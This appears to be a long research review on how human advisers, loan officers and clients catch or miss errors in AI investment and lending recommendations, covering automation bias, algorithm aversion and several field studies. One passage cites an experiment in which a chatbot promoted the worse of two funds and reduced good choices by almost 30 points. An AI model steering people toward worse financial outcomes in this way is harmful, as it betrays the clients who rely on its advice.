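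People can do worse with an AI's advice when they don't know how accurate it is. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had people read transcripts of an old television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was genuine, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. When the AI was right only 20% of the time and participants weren't told this, they did worse than they had on their own. Telling them its accuracy prevented this. An AI that was right 60% of the time helped them whether or not they knew its accuracy.

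Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people relied on the poorly performing AI because they expected it to be better than it was. But knowing the error rate isn't always enough to prevent overreliance. The students in Skitka's flight experiment underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. An advice firm may also have no error rate to give its staff.

Telling advisers to be more sceptical will probably lead them to overturn more good recommendations as well as more bad ones. If scepticism raised *h* to 60% and *f* to 6%, errors at the 5% rate would rise to 77. If advisers instead became more reserved, correcting only 20% of the bad recommendations and overturning 0.5% of the good ones, errors would fall to about 45. Better information is more promising because it can raise *h* without raising *f*. An adviser who reads in her meeting notes that the client has a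 £60,000 loan can reject a recommendation that assumes no debts, with little risk of being wrong.

### Unequal losses and other assumptions

So far, a missed error has cost as much as a wrong override. If a missed error costs *M* and a wrong override costs *W*, the review reduces losses only if

*e*·*h*·*M* > (1 − *e*)·*f*·*W*

At an error rate of 5%, human review reduces the total cost of errors only if a missed error costs at least 1.43 times as much as a wrong override. If a missed error costs two units and a wrong override costs one, the AI's 50 errors in 1,000 decisions would cost 100 units without review. With review, 30 missed errors and 28.5 wrong overrides would cost 88.5 units, so the total cost falls even though the number of errors rises from 50 to 58.5.

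For a defined-benefit pension transfer, the ratio could be far above two, since the client usually can't reverse a bad transfer but can often still make a good one later. For routine rebalancing, the two losses are probably similar.

A two-minute review also takes £1.67 of the adviser's time, so 1,000 reviews cost about £1,670. They save 11.5 units, where one unit is the cost of a wrong override, so they cover their own cost only if a wrong override costs about £145 or more. A cost that high is plausible for someone with a £400,000 pension, but not for someone who saves £50 a month.

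The calculation makes several other assumptions:

- A corrected output ends up right. An adviser who rejects a bad fund and picks another bad fund has corrected nothing, so *h* is lower than the share of bad recommendations she rejects.
- A wrong override leaves the client worse off. If the adviser swaps one suitable fund for another, it does little harm.
- The values of *h* and *f* stay the same when the AI's error rate changes. The research on rare targets suggests that both fall as errors become rarer. If they fell to 20% and 1% at an error rate of 5%, the adviser would correct 10 errors and add 9.5, so her review would make almost no difference.
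- All missed errors cost the same. If the adviser mostly catches the expensive ones, her review is worth more than the count suggests.
- The review has no effect beyond the case at hand. In practice, an adviser who reports an error may get the software fixed for everyone.

A firm also doesn't have to review everything. Suppose the software still gets 5% of the 1,000 clients' recommendations wrong, but 23 of those 50 errors fall among 100 clients with unusual circumstances. If the adviser reviews only those 100 cases, she corrects 9.2 errors and adds 2.3, so the total falls from 50 to about 43. Reviewing all 1,000 would raise the total to 58.5 and take ten times as long. As in the 120-case shift, selective review works only if someone picks the right cases.

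### The limits of agreement rates

Firms can easily record how often an adviser accepts the software's recommendations, but a very high rate isn't necessarily a sign of complacency. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects those 50 and accepts the rest, so she agrees with the AI 95% of the time. The imperfect reviewer accepts 30 of the bad ones and 921.5 of the good ones, for an agreement rate of 95.15%. A firm couldn't tell the two reviewers apart by their agreement rates, because chance alone would typically move such a rate by about 0.7 percentage points from one batch of 1,000 to the next. Someone who rejected 50 recommendations at random would also agree 95% of the time, but would make 95 errors on average.

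The reason is that the agreement rate combines good and bad overrides:

agreement rate = 1 − *e*·*h* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

Even if the firm knows *e*, it can't work out both *h* and *f* from the agreement rate alone, but it can work out an upper limit for *h*. If the software is wrong 5% of the time and an adviser accepts 99% of its recommendations, then out of every 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and she rejects 10. She therefore catches at most 20% of the errors. When the error rate is known, a very high agreement rate can show that a reviewer misses most errors, but not that she is complacent. Since no agreement rate can show that she catches them, the firm has to find out which outputs were wrong, either by rechecking a sample thoroughly or by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors.

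Two common research measures show how much people rely on AI but not whether they should have relied on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes both. "Switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to the AI's. "Weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's answer. For example, an analyst who forecasts a 4% return, sees the AI's forecast of 8% and settles on 6% has given its advice a weight of 50%.

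### Algorithm aversion

An adviser may also overturn good recommendations because she dislikes taking them from a machine. This is an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's output even though it is better than the alternative.

The best-known evidence is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with about 2,400 people. Participants predicted how well business students had done or how many airline passengers departed from each American state. In four studies, some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true answers, some made their own forecasts and saw how they did, some did both, and some did neither. In the other study, everyone did both. In all five studies, participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own.

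The model forecast more accurately than people in every study, with people's errors 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of those who had seen both sets of forecasts, 83% had seen the model beat the human. In three of the four studies that allowed a comparison, even those who had seen the model win chose it significantly less often than people who hadn't seen its results.

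Dietvorst and colleagues attribute algorithm aversion to how people react to mistakes. Seeing a model's errors lowered people's confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered their confidence in the human in only one. If advisers react similarly, they could overrule software too often for months after one obvious mistake. The same person can therefore show automation bias when she misses the software's errors and algorithm aversion after she notices one.

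*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, tested whether people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts. In one study, 288 people predicted students' scores on a maths test, from 0 to 100, and were offered a model that was off by 17.5 points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points. In a larger online study, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it, and 71%, 71% and 68% chose it when they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 points. The size of the allowed adjustment made no detectable difference. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model.

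Letting people adjust a model's forecasts is a good way to get them to use a good model, but a two-point adjustment can't fix a forecast that is off by 17.5 points. People evidently valued some control even when it was far too small to correct a typical error. A firm could give advisers similar token power over its software, and they might feel they were overseeing it.

Allowing larger adjustments doesn't guarantee better oversight. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports a prediction experiment with 292 people. Participants were 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm over an equally accurate human when they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and human involvement made the final decisions worse.

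People do not dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45%, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 30%. People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected the opposite.

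The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who hadn't seen any forecasts chose the algorithm more often than the human, and that later papers wrongly cited the work as evidence of a general aversion to algorithms. The preference for algorithms was also weaker when people had to give up their own estimate than when the alternative was a stranger's.

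People can rely on an algorithm more than on other people and still rely on it too little, as they did in the photograph experiment. The advice was the average of 415 people's guesses and was within a pound of the truth, so even a weight of 45% was too low.

More recent work treats aversion as situational. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual responses vary). They argue that aversion changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) found no aversion when people judged answers to economic questions.

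Xin Qin and colleagues analysed more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. MIT Sloan (2025) reports their view that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, and gives forecasting stock trends as an example. A pension client might therefore welcome an AI's forecast for shares but resist its advice on when to retire.

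### Whether people and AI do better together

The formula predicts that a reviewer can make a good system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested a similar idea in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an adviser does with an advisory tool.

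On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. That is a demanding comparison, because a firm choosing between its staff and its software has to know in advance which is better. The average also conceals large differences:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
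|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

People and AI together did better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an earlier study in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

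The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks. If we treat these combinations as reviews of the AI's answers, people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes in the bird task, where errors fell to 10%, and overturned at least 5.5% of its right answers in the hotel task, where errors rose to 31%. The same error rate can therefore justify a review by one group of people and not by another.

These were mostly experiments on narrow tasks where researchers knew the right answer, and the results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that average accuracy can be the wrong measure where rare errors are very expensive. A person may then be worth including even if she makes more mistakes overall, because some mistakes cost much more than others.

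*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that newer systems might do better. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the original pattern again. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. This shortfall looks larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear that combinations have got worse.

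The new analysis replicates an earlier one by the same researchers, and nearly all of its studies are new. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Fewer than a tenth of the results include how the AI performed on its own, so most studies still can't show whether the person improved on it.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. In an advice firm, the software might compare the costs of 3,000 funds while the adviser finds out whether the client's plans have changed. She would then add information the software lacks instead of second-guessing a comparison it does better than she can.

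Some evidence comes from investment itself. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank where an AI produced advice about investing in personal loans and bankers had the final say. The bankers significantly changed the type of advice but didn't lower its average quality. That could happen if their good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out, or if most of their changes made little difference to the client.

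## How finance professionals handle AI recommendations

At the German savings bank, the bankers' good and bad departures from the AI's advice roughly cancelled out, and the number of each can be estimated from the published figures. Few studies of finance professionals come this close to counting the AI errors that the professionals avoid. Most of the research is on lending, where it eventually becomes clear whether the borrower repaid.

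### Twenty-seven bankers and 24 loans

Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on more than a million personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73% of the time on loans it hadn't seen. In September 2021, they asked 27 experienced bankers to judge ten loans each, drawn from a set of 24, and to advise a typical customer on whether to invest in them. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan that the AI used, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation.

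Each banker rated a loan's risk of default on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest. The banker then saw the AI's risk rating and could change both answers. A correct recommendation, which meant advising investment in a loan that was repaid or advising against one that defaulted, could earn the banker €10. The exercise took about ten minutes, or half a minute per judgement.

The bankers matched the AI's investment recommendation in about 58% of cases before seeing its rating and in 70% afterwards. Their final recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

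These figures are enough for a rough count. The bankers made 270 final recommendations, so a 70% match means that about 81 differed from the AI's. Since the only options were to invest or not, exactly one side was right each time they differed. To end up 3 points behind, the bankers must have been right in about 36 of those cases and wrong in about 45:

(36 − 45) / 270 ≈ −0.03

If the AI was wrong about 27% of these loans, as it was in its general test, it made about 73 errors in the 270 cases. On that assumption, the bankers avoided about half of its errors but also went against it in about 23% of the cases where it was right.

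### A risk rating is not a recommendation

Most of those 81 disagreements weren't overrides in the usual sense, because the bankers never saw what the AI recommended. The researchers showed them only the AI's risk rating, so that they would think for themselves instead of accepting a yes or no.

A banker could therefore agree with the rating completely and still give the opposite advice. The AI recommended a loan if it expected investing to pay more than keeping the money, which depends on the interest as well as the risk. One of the loans was for €5,000 over three years at 19.99%. If a defaulted loan pays nothing, as in the formula the study used to pay customers, investing is worthwhile when the chance of default is below

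1 − 1/1.1999³ ≈ 42%

The AI rated this loan "moderate" risk, a category that runs from 40% to just under 60%, and recommended investing. Under this formula, its risk estimate must have been between 40% and 42%. But a banker who saw only "moderate" could not have known that, and most estimates in that range would have justified advising against the investment.

The 70% match therefore doesn't measure how often an adviser would accept a recommendation for a named bond fund. She would probably accept it more often. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 150 loan officers and other loan specialists approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications. Some saw the AI's full risk score, some saw only whether it was above a threshold, and some had no AI. With the threshold at 50%, decisions were 6 percentage points more accurate with the yes-or-no version than with no AI,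 but only about 2 points more accurate with the full score.

In that experiment, the specialists' own reading of an application added nothing to the AI's score, so they would have done best by following the score. Even with the full score, they were about 10 points less accurate than someone who used the information ideally. The yes-or-no version presumably helped by getting them to follow the AI more often, which would do harm whenever the AI was wrong.

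### Whether the bankers caught the errors

The 3-point difference doesn't show that the German bankers caught the AI's errors, because a banker who copied the AI every time would have a difference of zero and would have caught none.

The sample is also small. Judging from the average and the p-value, bankers could be anywhere from about 8 points less accurate than the AI to about 2 points more accurate. All the cases came from the same 24 loans. An AI that is wrong 27% of the time would make only six or seven mistakes on them, so the result depends heavily on which loans it got wrong.

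After the bankers saw the ratings, about 32 more of their recommendations matched the AI's than before. Some bankers may have corrected a mistake, and others may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Neither the paper nor its appendix separates the changes bankers made when the AI was right from those they made when it was wrong.

The appendix describes ten loans that the researchers later used with customers and gives the bankers' most common advice on each. The table shows the three loans that the AI got wrong and the €5,000 loan, where the AI was right and the bankers' most common advice was wrong.

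| Loan | AI's rating and recommendation | Bankers' most common rating and recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| €14,000 for a business, 18.25%, five years | Very high risk, don't invest | High risk, don't invest | Repaid |
| €12,000 for credit-card debt, 9.99%, three years | Low risk, invest | High risk, invest | Defaulted |
| €30,000 for renovations, 15.99%, five years | High risk, don't invest | Moderate risk, invest | Repaid |
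| €5,000 for renovations, 19.99%, three years | Moderate risk, invest | High risk, don't invest | Repaid |

The bankers' most common advice fixed the AI's mistake on the €30,000 loan and introduced a new one on the €5,000 loan, so both sides scored seven out of ten. (Repayment is an imperfect test of advice, since a sound loan can default through bad luck.)

The credit-card loan is the most revealing of the four. The bankers most often rated it "high risk", two levels riskier than the AI did, but their most common recommendation was still to invest. The borrower defaulted. "High risk" meant at least a 60% chance of default, and at 9.99% over three years, investing is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 25%. Many of the bankers seem to have noticed the danger and not acted on it, although the most common rating and the most common recommendation could have come from different bankers.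 If the pattern is real, a firm that recorded only final decisions would wrongly conclude that these bankers had missed the danger.

### Professionals who barely followed the AI

The German bankers moved some way towards the AI's recommendations, but professionals hardly followed the AI in a much larger experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources, to test whether human oversight stops a biased AI from causing discrimination.

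The applicants were drawn from more than 500 members of the public who had earlier played a game in which each received a loan of 100 units, saw it grow to 300, and decided how much to give back. The banking professionals looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to lend to. They could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and they earned more if the people they chose had given more back. The human resources professionals did a similar hiring task.

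About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, so it is hard to explain their rejections of the AI's recommendations as a principled refusal to discriminate.

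Rejecting the advice cost them money. The table shows the average repayment on a loan of 100 units for the banking professionals.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| From the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Choosing at random would have brought in about 108. The AI's advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers trained it on these same applicants and set none aside for testing. Still, having the AI did not measurably improve the professionals' results.

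A 45% override rate might look like vigilance, but the repayments suggest that these professionals rejected good recommendations almost as often as bad ones.

Their oversight didn't remove discrimination either. Without AI, the professionals as a group slightly favoured women. With the generic AI, this turned into a bias against women, most clearly among male professionals, and Italian applicants also did worse. The fair AI removed the gender gap, but German professionals who used it still preferred German applicants, even though the AI didn't use nationality.

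The professionals with AI mostly ignored it, but it could still pass on its bias. They made more than 11,000 choices in total, and a small push in the same direction can change the overall result without being noticeable in any one person's decisions. An advice firm could have the same problem if its software slightly favoured the firm's own funds. Each adviser might reject many recommendations and feel independent, while clients as a group ended up with more of those funds.

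*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But some may not have tried very hard. The professionals came from online panels, and those in banking earned an average of €4.40 from their choices. Still, the professionals weren't choosing at random, because their choices followed the preferences they had stated beforehand.

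Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. If this is true of advisers, a firm can't find out how much they rely on its software by asking them. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An adviser who never learns which of her overrides were mistakes has little chance of getting better at deciding when to override.

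### Lenders with real money at stake

Field studies of lending avoid some of these problems because the loans are real. In *Machine + Man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised experiment in which some lenders could use a slider to adjust an AI model's assessment of a borrower. On average, their adjustments helped predict how borrowers later performed, so the lenders evidently had information that wasn't in the model.

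In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied a car lender that randomly assigned loan applications to human underwriters or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit and had about 7% fewer defaults, and its advantage was greater for complex loans. But the underwriters worked separately from the algorithm, so the study can't show whether their review would have improved its decisions.

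*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a small-business lender in Zhejiang province, China, that relied on human loan officers until 2020 and then on AI alone. The lender brought officers back in mid-2023, partly to reach customers whose prospects were harder to judge from standard data. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate, and an officer decides.

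In 18,490 loans from 2024, loan officers on average lent 27% more than the AI recommended, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers eight more months to repay. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions were more profitable than the AI's terms would have been on 57% of the loans. The average gain was 1,044 yuan per loan, or about 9%.

The officers added more value when they used information that was hard to put into the model, such as a son's willingness to help pay the interest. They did worse when they had personal reasons to approve a loan or were probably tired. The table shows the estimated effect of each circumstance on the profit an officer added, as a percentage of the loan. The average officer added 0.21%.

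| Circumstance | Effect |
|---|---|
| The officer's notes discuss support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| The notes discuss lawsuits or odd cash flows | +0.44 |
| The officer and borrower come from the same home town | −1.00 |
| The officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| The borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |
| The decision falls in the busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
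| The decision falls around a national holiday | −0.39 |

The busiest hours alone reduced loan officers' contribution by about as much as officers added on average. This is some of the best evidence that workload affects reviewers in finance, and it comes from an ordinary busy period rather than an impossible shift of 120 cases. The largest loss was for borrowers who had other loans. Chen and colleagues attribute it to algorithm aversion, arguing that AI is particularly good at processing such cases.

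In July 2024, the company began judging its officers on how many of their loans defaulted as well as how many they approved. The penalty for a shared home town shrank from 1.57% to 0.31%, too small to distinguish from zero, but the penalty for the busiest hours grew from nothing to 0.60%. The change plausibly gave officers more reason to resist favouritism but also more to think about, which is harder when they are busy. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time.

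The profit estimates depend on the strong assumption that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms as on the officers'. That is doubtful, because the officers' loans were bigger but also cheaper and longer. Some of the estimated gain may also come from lending more. When Chen and colleagues assumed that customers would borrow the same amount whatever their limit, most of the effects in the table became smaller.

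The data cover only loans that an officer approved, which is a bigger limitation for studying how well officers catch errors. They exclude bad loans that the AI recommended and an officer refused, which are the mistakes human oversight is supposed to catch. They also exclude loans that officers wrongly refused.

A field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University comes closer to separating good overrides from bad ones. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that loan evaluators and a very accurate AI together did better than either alone. The gains came from a small number of cases where the AI was wrong, typically where the factors behind its recommendation seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators who disagreed with the AI too much made worse decisions.

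Some evaluators could see those factors and others couldn't. According to Lu, seeing them hardly changed how often people overrode the AI but made their overrides more accurate. Together, the evaluators and the AI refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. If this holds elsewhere, a firm could get better reviews without making its reviewers more sceptical. Seeing the AI's reasons may help an investment adviser less, though. "Low income, therefore low risk" is an obvious contradiction, but an AI that forecasts a 6% return from shares when it should have forecast 8% may give consistent reasons.

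### Analysts and advisers

The best-known study of analysts is *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), by Sean Cao and colleagues. They built an AI that used company reports, industry trends and economic data to predict stock returns, and it outperformed most human analysts. The analysts did better when understanding a company required knowledge that the data didn't contain, for example when the company was in financial distress or its value lay in assets like patents and brands. A model that combined the analysts' forecasts with the AI's information beat the AI alone and made fewer extreme errors.

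This is good evidence that analysts know something useful. But a computer combined the forecasts, giving each source the weight that past data justified. No analyst looked at the AI's forecast and decided whether to accept it. An analyst who did might give it too much weight, or too little because she was attached to her own forecast.

Advisers also bring their own biases to a review. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, surveyed 190 advisers at private banks in Western Europe. Advisers who held more shares tended to have clients who also held more. A difference of one standard deviation in the adviser's holdings went with a difference of 0.3 in the clients', and the link was weaker among older and more experienced advisers.

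That could happen because investors choose advisers who think like them. Baeckström and Matkovskyy therefore also asked the advisers to pick one of seven portfolios, from safest to riskiest, for each of ten fictional clients. The advisers' own holdings mattered much less here, but those who took more risk with their own money were still more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy gave the same ten cases to ChatGPT and Gemini, which generally recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did. The advisers' choices averaged 3.68 on the seven-step scale. When the prompts contained no information about the advisers, ChatGPT averaged 0.19 lower and Gemini 1.15 lower. The advisers answered in 2019 and 2020, before these models existed, so the study doesn't show how they would have reacted to the models' advice.

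When an adviser overrides an AI recommendation, she may not be correcting a mistake. Suppose a language model recommends 40% in shares for a pension client, and an adviser who keeps nearly all her own savings in shares raises this to 60%. She may have corrected an overcautious model, or she may have given her client the portfolio she would like for herself. The firm's records would look the same in both cases. With a loan, the firm would eventually find out who was right, but there is no single correct portfolio to compare hers with.

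No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given analysts, advisers or portfolio managers AI output with known flaws and counted how many they caught. A few studies come close. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that more than 300 managers and executives made more optimistic and less accurate share forecasts after consulting ChatGPT than after talking to peers, but forecasting shares wasn't their job. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot that promoted the worse of two funds reduced the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points, again among people who weren't finance professionals. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial to test how the accuracy of AI advice affects whether loan officers follow it. This is close to the missing experiment, but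 it concerns credit, and the registration contains no results.

### What each design can show about error-catching

Whether human review helps depends on how often reviewers correct wrong AI outputs and how often they overturn right ones. The study designs used so far differ in how well they can measure these two rates.

| Design | Studies | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
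| Professionals answer before and after seeing AI output, and researchers know the outcome | Yang and colleagues | Both rates, if researchers report results separately for right and wrong outputs | How people behave when they see the AI's answer first |
| Researchers randomly vary the AI or how they display it | Gaudeul and colleagues; Dreyfuss and Hoong | Whether the AI improves decisions, and whether its bias gets through | Which errors people noticed |
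| Researchers randomly vary whether lenders can adjust the AI's assessment | Costello, Down and Mehta | Whether human adjustments add information | How many of the AI's errors people missed |
| A firm records real changes to AI recommendations | Chen and colleagues | When changes tend to help or hurt | Cases that officers refused, and what would have happened on the AI's terms |
| People and AI work separately | Jansen, Nguyen and Shams; Cao and colleagues | Who is more accurate, and on which cases | Anything about reviewing |
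| Professionals advise without AI | Baeckström and Matkovskyy | Biases that a reviewer may bring | Reactions to AI output |

The before-and-after design has the most potential, but it probably makes reviewers look more independent than they are at work. The German bankers each committed to an answer before seeing the AI's rating. Advisers usually see the software's recommendation as soon as they open a case, so they may never form their own view. The design would be more informative if a second group saw the AI's answer first, because the difference between the groups would show how much error-catching depends on thinking about the case beforehand.

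Yang and colleagues could calculate the missing split without a new experiment, since they recorded every banker's answers before and after, but the result would be imprecise. With about 73 wrong outputs, a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way, and the true margin would be wider because those outputs came from so few loans. A study of portfolio advice would need more cases, and errors that researchers could identify in advance, such as a debt missing from the client's file.

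## How clients respond to AI investment advice

Researchers have rarely tested finance professionals with AI advice that contains deliberate errors, but they have tested ordinary investors this way. When an AI tool only advises, the client is the last reviewer. If software recommends an unsuitable fund to the woman with the £400,000 pension and her adviser approves it, only she can still refuse it.

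Clients have some advantages in overseeing AI investment advice. They can always refuse it, their own money is at stake, and they know things about their plans and debts that may not be in the file. But they usually know less than an adviser about funds and fees, and some have no adviser. Greubel and colleagues cite a July 2026 survey of 836 British retail investors, in which 54% had used AI to get investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

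### What a banker's name adds

The customer stage of the German savings bank study tested whether clients accept AI advice more readily when a banker is involved. In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers visiting two branches, and Yang and colleagues analysed the answers of 130. For each of ten loans, customers received €100 and chose whether to invest it or keep it, first without advice and then with it. At least one customer in ten would be paid according to one of these decisions, drawn at random, and the 20 winners received an average of €107.65.

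Yang and colleagues randomly assigned customers to be told that their advice came from an AI (45 customers), a banker who had worked with an AI (42), or a banker (43). The last two groups received the same advice, which was what the bankers had most often recommended after seeing the AI's ratings.

Customers followed advice from a banker with AI more than advice from an AI alone, although both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans. On the four loans where the advice was identical, they made the recommended choice 79% of the time when the label named a banker and an AI, and 68% when it named only an AI. After adjusting for factors such as age and the customers' first decisions, Yang and colleagues put the gap at 15.5 percentage points. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew an AI had helped. Evidently, customers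 followed the advice more because a banker was involved, not because they expected a banker and an AI to do better together.

The gap was 21 points for loans that the advice rated above moderate risk. For the other loans it was 9 points, which could be due to chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis has to isolate the label's effect mainly from the four loans with identical advice. That advice was not to invest in the two risky loans, whose borrowers defaulted, and to invest in the two safer ones, whose borrowers repaid. Customers may therefore rely on a banker more when the risk is high, or they may take a warning more seriously when it comes from a banker.

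The advice was also right on all four of these loans, which explains why following it paid off, but the result doesn't show whether customers would follow a banker's bad advice just as readily. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were 45% higher with the banker-with-AI label, but this estimate is based on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives losing the whole €100 much more weight than it has in money terms. If the gain came entirely from avoided defaults, it would amount to about eight fewer total losses per 100 decisions, or roughly €8 per decision.

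Another problem is that customers with either banker label also read that the bank manager's commission gave the manager no reason to mislead them. Customers with the AI label read nothing similar, so some of the effect may come from this assurance.

An online version of the experiment in 2024 removed several of these differences. It gave 87 German speakers identical advice on all ten loans, used similar descriptions of the two advisers, and put the accuracy of both at about 70%. People followed the banker with AI 71% of the time and the AI 65% of the time, a gap of 7 points after adjustment. That is less than half the gap in the bank, but the samples are small, so the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

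Other experiments don't show a general preference for advice with a human behind it. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, published in 2024 by the Ontario Securities Commission with the Behavioural Insights Team, reports an experiment in which 7,771 Canadians divided a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, bonds and cash. Most of them first received a suggestion from "Alex", a human, from Alex using an AI tool, or from "Kai", an AI. People's choices were 8.9% closer to the suggestion when it came from Alex with AI than when it came from Alex alone (p = 0.037), and 3.5% closer when it came from Kai. Neither difference met the researchers' significance threshold of 0.0125, which they had set because they were making several comparisons.

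South Korean investors trusted the AI more than the experts. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 189 people who had invested in funds the same recommendation, attributed either to certified experts or to an AI robo-adviser. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 4.79 for the AI and 4.44 for the experts. But these participants only described their attitudes, and the Canadians invested imaginary money. The German customers had met their bank's staff in person and could win real money, so their responses are probably the best evidence of how clients respond to their own bank.

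### Comfort and accuracy

Yang and colleagues explain the German result by emotional trust, the feeling of being comfortable relying on an adviser, whether or not the adviser is especially accurate. They draw on a theory that people can be persuaded either by the content of a message or by things around it, such as who delivers it. According to the theory, these surrounding things have more influence when a decision is difficult or uncertain.

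In the online experiment, before participants learned who would advise them, they guessed how often each kind of adviser would be right. Their guesses averaged close to 70% for an AI and were lower for a banker alone. Differences in expected accuracy didn't explain why people followed the banker with AI more. But among people who were unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement was associated with higher emotional trust, and people with higher emotional trust followed the advice more.

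This supports the explanation but does not prove it. Participants answered the questions about trust after making their decisions, so some may have felt more trust because they had already followed the advice. Accounting for emotional trust also lowered the label's average effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

If the explanation is right, a banker's name could make clients follow good and bad advice more often by the same amount. The consequences are then easy to calculate for a choice between two options. Let *q* be the share of advice that is right and *d* the increase in how often clients follow it. The share of right decisions changes by

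(2*q* − 1)*d*

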